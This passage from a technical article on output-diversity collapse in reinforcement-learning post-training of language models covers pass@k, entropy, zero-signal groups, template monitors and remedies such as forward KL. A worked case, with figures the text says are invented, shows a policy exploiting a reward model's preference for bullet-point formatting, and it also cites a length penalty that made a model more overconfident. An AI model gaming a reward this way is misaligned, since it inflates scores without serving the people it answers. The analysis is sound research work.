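Changing the mix of problems can make even the overall entropy misleading. When 90% of the training problems suited forward reasoning, about 90% of the model's solutions used it. The overall entropy would then be 0.33 nats, compared with 0.69 for an even split. That difference looks like narrowing, although accuracy was nearly perfect on both kinds of problem. Counting methods separately for each kind avoids this mistake.

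Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested a small model on an artificial task with two methods, one of them obviously better for each problem. In the *Echo Chamber* experiments, all the questions were of one kind, so there was less to gain from keeping several formats. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also don't report whether the mixed model could still solve a problem by the less suitable method, so it may have selected well and still lost range.

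### Fewer problems solved in 256 attempts

The best evidence for lost range comes from problems that a model could once solve and later can't, even with many attempts. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs on about 7,500 problems, with eight rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. They averaged the results on two harder tests:

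| | Epoch 5 | Epoch 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 37.3% | 37.7% |
| Pass@256 | 75.2% | 70.6% |

Fifteen more epochs brought almost no accuracy and cost 4.6 percentage points of pass@256. Their explanation starts from the formula for pass@k. If a policy solves a problem with probability p, a small increase in p raises pass@k at the rate

k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹

For k = 256, this is about 198 when p is 0.1%, but practically zero when p is one in eight. A problem with even one correct rollout out of eight is therefore probably close to its maximum pass@256 already. Further updates on it can't raise pass@256 much, but they still concentrate probability on the solutions the policy already favours. Over the run, the share of problems with at least seven correct rollouts out of eight rose from 16% to 64%.

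Chen and colleagues tested whether practice on solved problems helps with unsolved ones by restricting updates to problems with a particular number of correct rollouts. Updating only on problems with no correct rollouts raised pass@256 above the original model's level on the harder tests, while updating on problems with more correct rollouts tended to lower it.

The total also combines gains and losses. Some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, mostly early in training, but more problems stopped being solvable. Pass@256 can therefore fall even when the model has learned to solve new problems.

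A drop in pass@k doesn't show that the ability is gone. If the chance of solving a problem falls from 1% to 0.1%, pass@256 drops from 92% to 23%, but the policy still solves it occasionally. The measure mainly captures how readily the policy solves a problem. It doesn't measure layout, although Chen and colleagues reduced one layout effect by accepting a correct answer in any box in the response. The loss may also predate reinforcement learning, as most of it did in Olmo 3.

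### Six tests

No single test separates the three readings, but each of these rules some of them out:

| Test | Exploitation predicts | Useful selection predicts | Lost range predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score the answers with an independent measure | The reward rises but the independent score doesn't | Both rise | Little change in pass@1, lower pass@k |
| Strip or swap the layout and rescore | Much of the reward gain disappears | The gain in correctness remains | No particular result |
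| Ask for another format | The policy complies, with equally good answers | The policy complies, with worse answers | The policy fails to comply, or does worse than the original model in that format |
| Raise the temperature and k | Other templates reappear and are about as good | Other templates reappear but are worse | Other templates rarely reappear |
| Try unrelated prompts | The template appears where the reward would favour it | The template appears only where it helps | The template appears almost everywhere |
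| Retrain briefly with a changed reward | Starting from the original model, the template no longer takes over | Starting from the original model, it takes over again | Starting from the collapsed model, other templates return slowly or not at all |

### A worked case

Suppose a team trains an assistant with a reward model on questions about home repairs, law and health. Before training, 70% of its answers are in paragraphs and 30% are in bullet points under headings. After training, 95% are in bullet points under headings, and the average reward has risen from 1.24 to 1.96. These figures are invented.

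The team first asks specialists to check the facts, and they find 71% of the answers correct before training and 72% afterwards. The small gain in accuracy therefore can't explain much of the higher reward, but clearer writing might, because the reward was meant to measure more than accuracy.

An independent measure is also only useful if layout doesn't affect it. Lyu's rescoring showed that a change in where models write their answers can look like better answers. A layout change can also look like lost ability. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAR*, trained Qwen3-8B with three different reward models, and each time its score on grade-school mathematics fell from 32% to exactly zero. On a harder mathematics test, the same three trained models improved from 20% to between 36% and 73%. The scoring program probably could no longer find their answers to the grade-school problems.

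Next, the team removes the Markdown from the bulleted answers and adds it to the paragraphs, keeping the words the same, and runs the reward model again:

| | As plain text | With headings and bullets |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from the original model | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Answers from the trained model | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The layout adds 0.8 to the reward whichever model wrote the words. Its share rose by 65 percentage points, so formatting accounts for 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 of the total gain of 0.72, or nearly three-quarters. The remaining 0.20 comes from the content.

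This doesn't settle whether the formatting deserved the reward. The team shows the matched versions to readers, who prefer bullets for repair instructions but have no preference on law and health. The same template is therefore useful for repair questions but an exploit on law and health. Converting a table or nested list to plain text for the comparison can also lose information. Sun and colleagues removed only the markup from their own pairs and checked 50 of them by hand.

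When the team asks for plain paragraphs, the trained model complies 93% of the time, against 98% for the original, and its answers are just as accurate. It can still write in paragraphs, though it no longer does so by default. If it had not complied, the result would have been harder to interpret. *PrAg-PO* reports that a model trained with prompts for several formats ignored the requests unless the reward also covered the format. In such cases, writing the first few words of a paragraph for the model and letting it continue would help to distinguish a policy that can't use a layout from one that has no incentive to.

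The fourth test shows how much the model's tendency to write in paragraphs has weakened. If one early token decides the layout, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 changes odds of 19 to 1 against paragraphs to 19^(1/1.5), or about 7 to 1, so the share of answers written in paragraphs should rise from 5% to about 12%. A starting share of 0.01% would rise only to about 0.2%. If every question has the same share, 64 answers sampled at temperature 1 would include at least one written in paragraphs 96% of the time when the share is 5%, and 0.6% of the time when it is 0.01%.

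A template that never appears in a sample may still be possible: if none of 256 responses contains a paragraph, the true share that do could still be as high as about 1.2%, by the usual 95% limit. High temperatures also damage the text, so worse answers may be due to the temperature rather than the layout. A narrow range of outputs can't be attributed to training without the original model for comparison, and this comparison is missing for the frontier models that found few different solutions in 512 attempts.

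The team then tries letters of condolence, which were not in the training data. The original model used headings in 1% of them and the trained model uses them in 38%. The layout has spread well beyond the kinds of questions on which it was rewarded, as the goblins did. The model may still be able to write a plain letter, so the team should ask for one before concluding that it can't. The team should also check whether the reward model favours headings in condolence letters, as it might.

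Retraining takes the most resources of these tests and is the closest to a controlled experiment. The team retrains the original model but removes all markup before the reward model scores an answer. The share of bulleted answers levels off at 40%, mostly on questions about repairs. The reward for formatting was therefore the main cause of the collapse on the other questions. If bullets had taken over again, this test could not have shown whether the cause was their usefulness or simply the feedback that favours a common template.

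To test for lost range, one could train the collapsed model further, rewarding paragraphs instead. But GRPO can reinforce paragraphs only when they appear in the rollouts, so a slow recovery may mean that the model can still write paragraphs but rarely does.

Changing a reward to fix one problem can also create another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a reward model and a length penalty. Responses became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change.

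Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed collection of responses can't show whether a bias has been removed or replaced by another, because the new bias appears only in what the retrained policy writes. Before approving the new reward, the team therefore has to sample answers from the retrained assistant and check their accuracy, length and confidence as well as their layout. Rescoring the team's old answers with the markup removed would not be enough.

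## Warning signs before and during a training run

A team can run those tests only once it suspects that something has changed, and by then the policy may have been using one template for hundreds of steps. Some signs appear earlier, a few of them before reinforcement learning begins.

### Fine-tuning for too long

Teams often start reinforcement learning from whichever fine-tuned checkpoint is most accurate. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, found that this rule can pick the worst one. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 programming problems with worked reasoning and saved it at five points between 1.0 and 5.8 epochs. Each checkpoint then went through the same 400 steps of GRPO, with eight rollouts per problem, no KL penalty, and a reward only for programs that passed every test. The table shows averages over three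 random seeds:

| Epochs of fine-tuning | Entropy before GRPO (nats) | Pass@1 before GRPO | Peak pass@10 during GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 75.0% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 67.1% |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 60.8% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% |

The checkpoint with the highest accuracy before GRPO had the lowest peak. It peaked at step 50, while the checkpoint with the least fine-tuning kept improving until step 250.

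The size of the effect depends on the evaluation. The peaks come from tests run during training, with 20 samples per problem. When Aphale and Liu drew 128 samples per problem, the trained models scored between 55.3% and 64.3%. The 5.8-epoch checkpoint was still the worst, but the 1.9-epoch checkpoint was the best. In this evaluation, GRPO lowered pass@10 at every depth, including for the 1.0-epoch checkpoint.

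Aphale and Liu measured entropy only at the first token after the prompt. An entropy of 0.227 nats is about as uncertain as a 94-to-6 choice between two tokens, and 0.120 nats is about as uncertain as a 97-to-3 choice. These figures can't be compared with entropy averaged over a whole response.

Steady token entropy is weak evidence that layouts are still varied, but very low entropy at the start of a response is still a warning sign. If the first token determines the template, structural entropy can't exceed the entropy of that token, so a nearly fixed first token means a nearly fixed layout. Applying Aphale and Liu's result to layout is an inference, because they counted correct programs rather than templates, and their fine-tuning taught only one format, in which reasoning is followed by code.

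Raising entropy artificially did not help. Aphale and Liu retrained the 5.8-epoch checkpoint with label smoothing, which spreads a tenth of the target probability evenly over the vocabulary. This gave the highest entropy in the study but the lowest peak pass@10, 21.4%. They argue that smoothing moved probability from correct tokens to irrelevant ones. However, the smoothed model's pass@1 before GRPO was 60%, also the highest in the study, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The comparison used only one seed.

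### How many groups carry no signal

Aphale and Liu trace the failure to zero-signal groups. Suppose each of eight rollouts for a problem is correct with probability p, independently of the others. All eight are correct with probability p⁸, and all eight are wrong with probability (1 − p)⁸. These outcomes exclude each other, so the expected share of zero-signal groups is

p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸

At p = 0.02, the first term is practically zero and the second is 0.98⁸ = 0.851, so about 85% of groups give GRPO no learning signal.

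| Chance that a rollout is correct | Zero-signal groups of eight |
|---|---|
| 2% | 85% |
| 8.3% | 50% |
| 18.7% | 19% |
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 98% | 85% |

The 5.8-epoch checkpoint started at 18.7% and, in one seed, fell to 2% by step 200. Doubling the group size from 16 to 32 rollouts only halves the accuracy at which half the groups contain no correct rollout, from 4.2% to 2.1%.

Aphale and Liu put DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B through the same procedure at four depths, with starting accuracies between 35% and 41%. At most about 3% of its groups would have lacked a signal, and GRPO slightly improved its pass@10 at every depth.

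The formula does less to explain why the Qwen policy declined than why it failed to recover. Without a KL penalty, a zero-signal group produces no gradient, so it can't lower accuracy. Accuracy had already fallen to 8.5% by step 50, when about half the groups should still have had a signal. Aphale and Liu suggest that leftover optimizer momentum and weight decay caused part of the later decline, but did not test this.

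A log of this share should separate groups that were all right from groups that were all wrong, because a policy that is right 98% of the time has as many zero-signal groups as one that is right 2% of the time. The team should also count zero-signal groups directly instead of estimating their share from average accuracy. If a policy always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, its average accuracy is 50% and the formula gives a share of 0.8%, but every group is a zero-signal group. The 85% figure was calculated from average accuracy on test problems, not from a count of training groups.

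### Two entropy thresholds

Aphale and Liu turn their results into a check with two stages:

1. Before GRPO, flag a checkpoint as high risk if its entropy is below 0.18 nats.
2. At step 150, stop the run if entropy has dropped by more than 50% since step 10. This stage uses the lowest entropy among five test prompts, whereas the first uses the average over 40.

Stopping at step 150 saves 250 of the 400 steps, or 62.5% of the run. These are the results of the check for one seed, with peak pass@10 again averaged over three:

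| Epochs | Entropy before GRPO | Drop by step 150 | Flagged by | Peak pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.249 | 24% | Neither stage | 80.6% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 44% | First stage | 75.0% |
| 2.9 | 0.137 | 56% | Both | 67.1% |
| 3.8 | 0.192 | 28% | Neither stage | 60.8% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 64% | Both | 48.1% |

The 3.8-epoch checkpoint passed both stages but had the second-worst peak. The 1.9-epoch checkpoint failed the first stage but did best in the evaluation with 128 samples. In their conference slides, Aphale and Liu recommend rejecting any checkpoint below the threshold. The paper only calls such checkpoints high risk, which fits these results better.

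The thresholds may not transfer to other models. Aphale and Liu chose them using the same five checkpoints that appear in the table, and they claim only that lower entropy means higher risk. DeepSeek's average entropies, 0.185 to 0.399 nats, were all above the 0.18 threshold. But at 5.8 epochs, the reported spread implies that at least one of the three seeds fell below it, and the average peak was 88.8%. The threshold fitted to one code model would probably have raised a false alarm on the other. A model that writes essays, or one with a different prompt format, could have a very different normal range.

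It is also unclear how much entropy adds to simpler information. Across the 15 Qwen runs, peak pass@10 had a correlation of +0.69 with entropy and −0.75 with pass@1. The number of epochs alone ranks the five averages perfectly. Entropy would be more useful for comparing checkpoints with different training histories, which this experiment did not do.

*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) supports checking two other measures, the loss on held-out reasoning examples and pass@k at large k. Across hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, it found that these predicted mathematics results after GRPO much better than pre-GRPO accuracy did. Aphale and Liu found pass@64 less helpful because it ranged only from 89.7% to 93.2% across their Qwen checkpoints. It may work better for choosing between very different models than between stages of one fine-tuning run.

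### Signals that moved before success fell

*RAGEN-2* gives the clearest account of when warning signs appear in agent training. In the runs without filtering, Wang and colleagues saw the mutual-information proxy drop early, well before task success declined, while entropy stayed high. They conclude that the proxy can serve as an early warning, but they did not set a threshold in advance and count how often it correctly predicted a decline.

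Some of their other results suggest that such an alarm would sometimes be misleading. Compared with ordinary training, keeping only the most and least successful rollouts for each prompt lowered the proxy from 0.83 to 0.20 but raised the success rate from 12.9% to 16.8%. Making the environment more random also lowered the proxy, so a change in the task could trigger the alarm.

Wang and colleagues tracked the length of reasoning in eight runs, on tasks ranging from puzzles to spatial navigation, and it became shorter in all of them. They interpret this as a sign of template collapse. But one of those runs used the variance filter, which helped to preserve mutual information, so shorter reasoning alone can't distinguish a collapsing run from a healthy one.

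A change in the number of turns an agent takes may also be a warning sign. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) reports a series of failed search-agent runs in which the turn count jumped and the reward fell about 15 steps later. As a rule of thumb, Verma suggests an alarm at 1.5 times the starting count. *LEGO-RL* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter coding agent whose average turn count instead fell toward one as the run collapsed. An alarm should therefore cover both increases and decreases.

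The share of zero-signal groups gave a late warning in the *LEGO-RL* run. An analysis of the logs put the end of learning at step 17, but the share reached 100% only at two of the last three steps of the 29-step run. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another 30-billion-parameter run in which all four rollouts per prompt became nearly identical after step 20, and the policy loss was exactly zero for the next 50 steps. During that time only the KL penalty was still acting, so the policy drifted back towards the reference model, which could look like recovery on a KL graph.

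### The opening and the gap in pass@k

Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, give the best reason to watch how responses begin. They studied Countdown, where a program can list every valid solution, and grouped solutions by their first number and operation. When the target is 24 and the numbers are 4, 5, 7 and 9, for example, one group contains the solutions that begin with "4 ×". Between steps 25 and 450 of a GRPO run, the entropy of these openings among correct answers fell from 1.585 to 0.760 nats, which is a drop from 4.9 to 2.1 effective openings.

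Most of the change happened in the opening of the solution, before the first calculation. Zhou and Li scored the same solutions under early and late checkpoints and found that the average loss of log-probability per token was 11 times as large in the opening as in the rest of the solution, and 16 times as large in a separate PPO run. The late PPO model had almost stopped starting some kinds of solution that it could still complete. When Zhou and Li wrote a rarely used opening for it, it completed a valid solution of that kind 21.2% of the time, compared with 1.8% without help.

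These openings show which solution strategy a response uses, not how it is laid out. To monitor layout, a team can track the share of responses whose first sentence follows the most common template, a measure Xiao and colleagues applied to self-introductions.

The PPO run also shows how pass@1 and pass@k can separate:

| Step | Pass@1 | Pass@64 | Gap | Share of valid solutions found in 320 attempts |
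|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.1% | 50.0% | 44.9 | 33.7% |
| 75 | 12.9% | 48.2% | 35.3 | 28.3% |
| 150 | 32.3% | 44.1% | 11.8 | 15.2% |
| 275 | 28.5% | 37.6% | 9.1 | 11.1% |

In this run, pass@64 was already falling at step 75, well before pass@1 turned down. Pass@1 was still lower at step 275 than at step 150. The gap between the two is harder to interpret because it also shrinks when pass@1 improves, so a shrinking gap is a warning only if pass@k itself is falling. From step 50 to step 150, the gap shrank by 33.1 percentage points, of which 27.2 came from higher pass@1 and only 5.9 from lower pass@64.

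Pass@64 also understated the narrowing, falling by about an eighth over those 100 steps while the share of solutions found fell by more than half. It was also a late signal in the *Echo Chamber* experiments, so a team that counts templates should not wait for pass@k to fall before acting on those counts.

### Surges of entropy in agent training

Engineers who worry about falling entropy can be wrong to welcome a rise, as Li, Im and Li (2026) found in *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*. They trained Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on household tasks in a text-based world and on shopping in a simulated online store. Entropy first fell as the agents learned the required action format. It then rose sharply, subsided and rose again, often several times in one run.

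Their explanation starts from the similarity between successful and failed attempts. Both contain many of the same actions, and the model represents them in similar ways internally, so an update that makes a failed attempt less likely can also make successful ones less likely. In their simplified model, the average log-probability of a group of attempts changes in proportion to

Σ Aⱼcⱼ

where Aⱼ is the advantage of attempt j, and cⱼ is the average dot product between its gradient and the gradients of the whole group. Suppose two successes have an advantage of +1 and a c of 0.2, and two failures have an advantage of −1 and a c of 0.5. The sum is 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6, so the attempts become less likely on average. Probability spreads to other responses, and entropy rises. The more varied attempts that follow interfere with each other less, which lets successful behaviour recover until the attempts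 become similar again.

The extra variety was often of poor quality. Li and colleagues sampled 1,024 attempts at each of several checkpoints and found that attempts during surges had more repeated sentences and more references to product features that were not on the web page. These problems could persist after entropy returned to normal, because an attempt with repeated sentences still earned a reward if it ended in the right purchase. In one run with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, reward fell to zero after a surge.

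A return to normal entropy therefore doesn't prove recovery either. Someone who sees an agent's entropy rise should also check the share of repeated sentences and read a few attempts. Li and colleagues contrast these cycles with single-turn mathematics, where entropy usually falls and stays low, so the pattern may be less relevant to a policy that answers in one turn.

### Building a monitor

None of these signals counts layouts directly. A team that cares about layout can add a small monitor of its own:

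1. Choose fixed held-out prompts. Set aside about 128 prompts that training will never use. They should cover the main kinds of request, plus some that the reward does not cover, since a rewarded habit can spread there.
2. Freeze the labels. Write the rule for labelling templates before the run, at a coarse and a fine level, and test it by hand on responses from the starting policy. Include an "other" label. If that category grows, a new template may have appeared.
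3. Measure a baseline before step 0. Sample the starting policy several times with the settings that every later check will use, including the temperature, length limit and chat template. The differences between these batches show how much the figures vary without any training.
4. Check often at first. Sample every 10 steps for the first 100 steps and every 50 steps after that.
5. Fix the alarm rule. For example, raise an alarm if the most common template's share is at least 0.10 above the baseline, and the rise is more than two standard errors, at two checks in a row.
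6. Read samples. When an alarm goes off, someone should read about 30 responses from the baseline and 30 from the current policy, mixed together and without dates. The same person should also read some at scheduled points when there is no alarm.

Early checks matter because layouts can change quickly. In *Echo Chamber*, they changed within the first epoch. In Aphale and Liu's runs, the differences between checkpoints were already visible at step 50, the first step they checked.

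Each check should record the most common template's share and the effective number of templates separately for each kind of prompt, along with the most common opening and the response length. The zero-signal shares and the mutual-information proxy can be computed from the training rollouts without extra samples. Pass@64 needs at least 64 responses per problem, so a team could measure it on a small subset of problems every few hundred steps.

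### How many samples a check needs

Suppose the most common template's share rises from 0.40 to 0.55. With n independent responses, the standard error of a measured share p is √(p(1 − p)/n). At p = 0.40, this is 0.09 for 32 responses and 0.03 for 256.

Both the baseline and the later share contain sampling error, so the standard error of the change is larger than that of either share alone. It is 0.12 with 32 responses each time and 0.04 with 256. The rise of 0.15 is 1.2 standard errors with 32 responses, which chance could easily produce, and 3.4 with 256.

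Several responses to one prompt count for less than the same number from different prompts. If a policy always answers recipe requests with a list, eight answers to one recipe request reveal little more than a single answer would. With m responses per prompt, and a correlation of ρ between the labels of two responses to the same prompt, the effective sample size is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The table assumes ρ = 0.5 and a share of 0.40:

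| Prompts × responses | Total responses | Effective sample size | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 × 1 | 256 | 256 | 0.03 |
| 32 × 8 | 256 | 57 | 0.06 |
| 128 × 4 | 512 | 205 | 0.03 |

The design in the top row measures the overall share most efficiently, but it cannot measure variety within a prompt because it has only one response per prompt. A team can measure both by sampling four responses to each of 128 prompts. The standard error of a change is then about 0.05, so a rise of 0.10 is about two standard errors.

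Using the same prompts at every check can reduce the error further. If the team calculates the change for each prompt and then averages the changes, lasting differences between prompts cancel out. The team should also calculate the standard error from these changes and treat the figures above as a guide for planning.

### False alarms, missed cases and cost

Nobody has tested this procedure as a whole. Experiments support some of its parts, such as checking early and watching openings. The spacing of the checks, the 0.10 margin and the rule of two checks in a row are judgements based on the arithmetic.

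Repeated checks make false alarms likely. A run of 1,000 steps would have 28 checks on this schedule. If nothing changed and the checks were independent, about 48% of runs would have at least one reading above two standard errors. Requiring two such readings in a row cuts this to between 1% and 2%. The true figure would be somewhat higher because all the checks share one baseline, which is a reason to sample the baseline heavily. The stricter rule also misses more real changes, because a rise of 0.10 would exceed two standard errors only about half the time at any one check.

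A real shift in formats can also cause a false alarm about collapse, because an early shift can reverse, as it did in *Spurious Rewards* and in one *Echo Chamber* run. An alarm on the dominant format's share would show that the mix had changed, but not where it would settle. An entropy floor can also cause false alarms. Verma recommends intervening when token entropy stays below 0.10 for about 10 steps and ranks entropy as the most predictive graph, but also lists runs in which low entropy accompanied useful learning.

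The most systematic test of early warnings gives reason for caution. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, compared 100 failed training runs with 200 similar healthy ones. Shortly before a failure, with 2% of the planned training budget to go, the best language models ranked a failing run above a healthy one 73% of the time, when guessing would achieve 50%. With one false alarm allowed per five healthy runs, the best general-purpose monitor caught 41% of failures. (A KL threshold did better, but KL was also the criterion for labelling 38 of the failures.)

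If one run in ten fails, such a monitor would catch about four of the ten failures in 100 runs and raise 18 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in five would be real. The forecasters in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* saw logged curves and descriptions of the runs, not sampled responses, and the failures were not specifically about layout. Counting templates might work better for format collapse, but it has not been tested comparably. An alarm therefore justifies reading samples and saving a checkpoint, but it is a weak reason to stop a run automatically.

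A monitor can also miss a collapse if its labels leave out the feature that changed, and accuracy may not reveal the collapse either. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites a case from other research on deployed agents in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 while output diversity fell to less than a sixth of its earlier level. Reading outputs on a regular schedule is the main protection against missing such changes.

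These checks add a modest amount of compute. A check with 512 responses generates as many responses as one step of R1-Zero's training. If responses are about equally long, 28 checks would add roughly 3% to the generation in a 1,000-step run of that size. With only 128 rollouts per step, as in *RAGEN-2*, the same checks would add about 11%, so the team might prefer to use fewer prompts or check less often. Labelling by text search takes almost no extra compute, whereas a language-model judge has to read all 14,336 responses.

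## Which remedies work

Few tests of remedies have counted layouts. Most have counted solution strategies or measured how much answers differ in meaning, so a remedy can do well even if every answer has the same headings in the same order. Some remedies have already come up: filtering prompts by reward variance made agents more successful, a higher KL coefficient preserved some formats in one *Echo Chamber* run, and stopping supervised fine-tuning earlier worked better than raising entropy afterwards. The others change the training objective, the examples the policy learns from, or how developers sample the finished model.

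### Forward KL

The usual KL penalty, called reverse KL, averages log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] over responses from the current policy. Forward KL averages log[π_ref(y)/π(y)] over responses from the reference model. When a template is disappearing, it is rare in the policy's samples but still appears in the reference model's.

Suppose the reference model uses template A 60% of the time and template B 40% of the time:

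| B's share in the policy | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.46 | 1.18 |
| 0.01% | 0.51 | 3.01 |
| 0 | 0.51 | Infinite |

Losing B completely raises reverse KL to only ln(1/0.6), or 0.51 nats. With a coefficient of 0.001, that is a penalty of about 0.0005, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Forward KL grows without limit as the probability of B approaches zero.

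The optimum changes too. Maximising the expected reward minus β times the forward KL gives

π*(y) = β π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y))

where λ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If A and B earn the same reward, their shares stay at 60% and 40%, as under reverse KL. If B earns an extra 0.1, A keeps these shares:

| β | A's share, reverse KL | A's share, forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 36% | 37% |
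| 0.04 | 11% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 0.007% | 5.8% |
| 0.001 | Practically 0 | 0.6% |

Forward KL therefore offers the most protection when the reward slightly favours one layout, but it also protects wrong answers. If the reference model is wrong half the time and β is 0.2, the optimal policy is wrong 9% of the time under forward KL and 0.7% under reverse KL.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, avoid most of this cost by applying forward KL only to questions that the starting model already answers reliably:

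1. Before training, sample eight answers to each question from the starting model.
2. If enough of them are correct (six for a Llama model, seven for Qwen), sample one more answer and store it if it is correct too.
3. On these questions, train the policy to keep the stored answer likely.
4. On all other questions, use ordinary reinforcement learning without a KL penalty.

Forward KL equals the negative log-probability of the reference model's answers plus a constant, so step 3 trains the model to imitate the stored answers. This step doesn't need the reference model in memory during training.

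Li and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a remedy preserves layout. They prepared a model to answer database questions in five styles, each with a recognisable opening, and trained it with GRPO. They then sampled 32 answers per question and labelled each by its opening, with a sixth label for anything else. With reverse KL, most answers ended up in one style, while with forward KL the model kept using several. This is encouraging, but it is one test on one specially prepared model, and models may hold on to newly learned styles more or less firmly than to layouts from pretraining.

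The accuracy results come from ordinary models. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after training on BIRD, a set of database questions. Spider is a second set with different databases, and the last column averages pass@k over six mathematics tests unrelated to the training.

| Training | BIRD, top answer | BIRD, pass@16 | Spider, top answer | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
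| None | 42.4% | 75.0% | 71.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
| GRPO without KL | 58.5% | 67.7% | 73.0% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 71.0% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| Forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 77.4% | 85.7% | 61.0% |

On BIRD itself, the two kinds of KL gave almost the same results, and both left pass@16 below the starting model's. Compared with the other two methods, however, forward KL prevented about 40% of the loss in pass@16 on Spider and all of the loss on mathematics.

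Li and colleagues blame reverse KL for collapse because it favours concentrating on one high-probability solution. The evidence is mixed, since reverse KL raised pass@16 on BIRD compared with no penalty. Their comparison of forward and reverse KL also changed more than the direction, because the forward version gave the policy extra practice on stored correct answers, and only on questions it could already solve. A fairer test would apply reverse KL to the same questions.

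Protecting more questions preserves more variety but eventually lowers accuracy. Li and colleagues also tested a related version of the method based on Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each policy with the average of the two. When they protected every question, Pass@16 on BIRD rose to 76.6%, above the starting model, but the accuracy of the top answer fell from 62.8% to 57.4%. They recommend protecting only questions with eight correct answers out of eight, which made up 8% of the data. With that setting, Pass@16 was 73.5% and top-answer accuracy was 61.4%.

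### A stronger version of the usual penalty

A team can also keep reverse KL and raise its coefficient. d'Aliberti and colleagues tried six values from 0.001 to 0.3 on a model with half a billion parameters, using their ModeBench benchmark. At 0.3, the penalty worked very well on the ingredient problems. Two correct answers had a 0.93 chance of being different solutions, and pass@8 was 82.5%. The starting model's solutions to these problems were already varied, so staying close to that model was enough.

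On the equation problems, the same coefficient limited pass@8 to 20.7%, compared with 81.6% for the replay method described below. A strong KL penalty is thus a reasonable first choice when the starting model's outputs are already varied and fairly accurate, but a poor one when the model still has much to learn.

### Dividing rewards by frequency

Inverse probability scaling addresses the feedback that favours whichever template is already common. Sinha and colleagues replace the reward r for an outcome o with

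r̃(o) = r(o) / max(p̂(o), ε)

where p̂(o) is the outcome's share of the rollouts in the group, and ε is a small number that keeps rare outcomes from earning enormous rewards. To apply this to layout, a team would treat each template as an outcome.

Take eight rollouts, of which five are correct in template A, two are correct in template B and one is wrong:

| Answer | Rollouts | Scaled reward | Advantage, ordinary GRPO | Advantage, scaled |
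|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, template A | 5 | 1/0.625 = 1.6 | +0.38 | −0.32 |
| Correct, template B | 2 | 1/0.25 = 4 | +0.38 | +1.58 |
| Wrong | 1 | 0 | −2.65 | −1.58 |

Ordinary GRPO treats the two templates alike, so A gains more in total because it has more rollouts. With scaling, the update favours B, and correct answers in A get a negative advantage. A group in which every answer is correct would be a zero-signal group under GRPO, but with scaling it still moves the policy towards the rarer template.

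In the simplified model with one logit per outcome, Sinha and colleagues show that each logit changes at the rate

rᵢ − pᵢ Σ rₖ

The outcomes' shares stop changing when they are proportional to their rewards, so two equally rewarded templates end up at 50% each, whatever their starting shares.

Proportional shares are a drawback when the templates differ in quality. If A is right 90% of the time and B 30%, the shares settle at 75% and 25%, and overall accuracy is 75%, compared with 90% for A alone. Partial credit can do more damage. Suppose the correct answer earns 1, and each of 20 wrong answers earns 0.1 for being in the right format. Together, the wrong answers then have two-thirds of the total reward, and their probability settles at two-thirds.

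The labels also matter. If every response in a group of eight counts as a separate outcome, each has a one-eighth share, so all the rewards grow by the same factor and GRPO's normalisation cancels the change.

The clearest demonstration is on a toy grid with four equally good regions, where GRPO with an entropy bonus put most of its probability on one region and the scaled version covered all four. Scaling cut the distance between the policy's distribution and the target from 0.028 to 0.003, but by less than a third in a four-dimensional version of the grid. Sinha and colleagues also report less collapse on reasoning puzzles and in molecule design, with performance at least as good as the baseline. In all of these tests, they measured collapse in outcomes rather than in layouts.

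### Entropy bonuses

An entropy bonus can keep the policy uncertain about the next token without restoring any of the lost templates. In the earlier example with 300-token responses, restoring all of them would add only about 0.005 nats of entropy per token, and slightly more varied wording would increase the bonus by the same amount.

The bonus is also weakest for a template that has almost disappeared. Its push on an option's logit is proportional to

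−p (log p + H)

where p is the option's probability and H is the entropy of the choice. For a choice between two templates, the push on the rarer one is 0.20 when its share is 10%, 0.05 when its share is 1%, and 0.001 when its share is 0.01%. An entropy bonus may therefore slow the loss of a template if it is there from the start, but it does little to restore one later.

Entropy bonuses can still improve training. When d'Aliberti and colleagues tuned their ordinary runs for accuracy, a small bonus was the best setting on two of five tasks. It raised pass@8 on Countdown from 49% to 64%. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* found that a large bonus can turn the text into nonsense.

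### Rehearsing every solution

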